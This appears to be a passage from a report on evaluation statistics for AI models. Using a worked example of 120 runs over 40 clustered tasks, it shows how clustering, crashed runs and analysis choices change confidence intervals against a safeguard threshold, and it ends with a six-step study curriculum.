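Good software prevents some mistakes. Chandrahas checked evalci's interval formulas and its McNemar and multiple-comparison routines against statsmodels, an established statistics library, and its permutation test against a count of every possible outcome. evalci also has 100 automated tests. Few evaluation teams would check their own scripts as thoroughly. The check on the bootstrap intervals is fairly weak, though, because Chandrahas tested their coverage on 200 simulated data sets, too few to distinguish 95% coverage reliably from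 93%.

Even correctly written software needs the right instructions from its user. Suppose a team runs a model three times on each of 40 tasks and saves the results in a file with 120 rows, one per run. The model passes 72 runs. Four tasks have no scores because all three of their runs crashed. Of the other 36 tasks, the model passes 18 in all three runs, 6 in two, 6 in one and 6 in none. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes more than 50% of such tasks.

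The 40 tasks come from eight software projects, five from each, but the file does not list the projects. Out of 15 runs per project, the model passed 15, 15, 14, 13, 10, 3, 2 and 0. All four crashed tasks belong to the last project. The table shows how much the answer depends on decisions that cannot be made from the file alone. The last three rows use Student's multiplier.

| Analysis | Score | 95% interval |
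|---|---|---|
| Treat the 120 runs as separate tasks (a mistake) | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| Benchmark accuracy, crashes count as failures | 60% | 54% to 66% |
| Generalized accuracy, unrelated tasks, crashes count as failures | 60% | 47% to 73% |
| Generalized accuracy, unrelated tasks, crashes left out | 67% | 53% to 80% |
| Generalized accuracy, eight clusters, crashes count as failures | 60% | 27% to 93% |

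Three of these intervals are entirely above 50%, and two are not.

The developer's promise concerns "such tasks", so the team needs generalized accuracy. A program given only the scores cannot determine which kind of accuracy the team needs.

In evalci, the user can resample whole tasks or whole projects. Both are valid uses of the same function, but resampling tasks ignores the link between tasks from the same project. Accounting for that link here raises the standard error from 6.7 to 14.0 points. To do this, someone has to know which project each task came from and add a project column.

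**Whether failed runs count depends on why they failed.** If the model's own code used up the memory, the crashes are failures. If the team set the memory limit too low, it should raise the limit and rerun the four tasks. Leaving the tasks out would be reasonable only if the crashes were unrelated to task difficulty. The mixed-model option in evalstats requires the same condition, as its documentation says. An example in that documentation also turns on a repair option that fills in missing runs when only some of a task's runs are present. The program can list the changes it made, and users should read that list before the results.

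The file doesn't show whether the team planned the test. It would look the same if these were the best results from ten prompts, if the team had stopped at 40 tasks because the score had just moved above the threshold, or if the analyst had tried all five rows of the table and kept the most convenient one. In each case, the program would print a 95% interval whose real coverage is below 95%.

The best reading of this file is that the score does not show whether the model passes more than half of such tasks. A newcomer with evalci and no training could easily report the first row instead. Software can replace most of the arithmetic, and a well-designed program could do more by prompting the user for a cluster column and stopping until they explain each blank. Someone would still have to know which column to use and why each blank occurred.

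AI assistants might help, because they can read the tasks and logs as well as the scores. The AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect recommends a plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor tests, read logs and analyse results. An assistant with access to the tasks and logs could notice that five tasks use the same project, or find out why a run crashed, but it may not do so reliably.

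A team can measure an assistant's reliability by testing it on files for which the team already knows the answer. The team could give the assistant the 120 rows and the logs, ask for a 95% interval, and record whether the assistant finds the projects, asks about the crashes and states which accuracy it is estimating. The team should repeat the test many times, because ten good answers out of ten would give a lower bound of only about 74% on the assistant's success rate with that file, and other files might be harder.

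### An order of study

The order below is this report's suggestion, not an established curriculum. It starts with single scores because every later method changes either the standard error or the question being asked. Power comes after the other calculations because planning a test requires estimates of the variation they deal with. Learners should work through each exercise in basic Python first, then check the result with one of the packages above. Mixed models can wait until all six steps feel routine.

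| Skill | Exercise | Sign of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intervals | Simulate 10,000 suites of 20 tasks for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. Count how often the usual and Wilson intervals contain 90%. | Gets about 88% and 96%, and can explain why perfect scores cause nearly all the misses of the usual interval |
| 2. Repeated runs | Calculate the standard error for the file above from the 120 runs, then from the 40 task averages, counting crashes as failures. | Gets 4.5 and 6.7 points, knows which is right, and can say whether more runs or more tasks would help |
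| 3. Clusters | Recalculate the standard error using the eight project totals. | Gets about 14 points, and asks where the tasks came from before analysing the next file |
| 4. Paired comparisons | Two models disagree on 30 of 200 tasks, and A wins 21 of them. Calculate the p-value and the interval for A's lead. | Gets 0.043 and about +0.7 to +11.3 points, and can explain why overlapping separate intervals don't settle the matter |
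| 5. Power | Plan a test that can detect a 5-point lead when the models disagree on 10% of tasks. Check the plan by simulation. | Gets a little over 300 tasks, and writes down in advance what the team will do if the result is unresolved |
| 6. Reporting | Describe the results of the 120-row file in one paragraph and give it to a colleague who has not seen the data. | The colleague can state the number of tasks and runs, the accuracy meant, the clusters and the treatment of crashes without asking |
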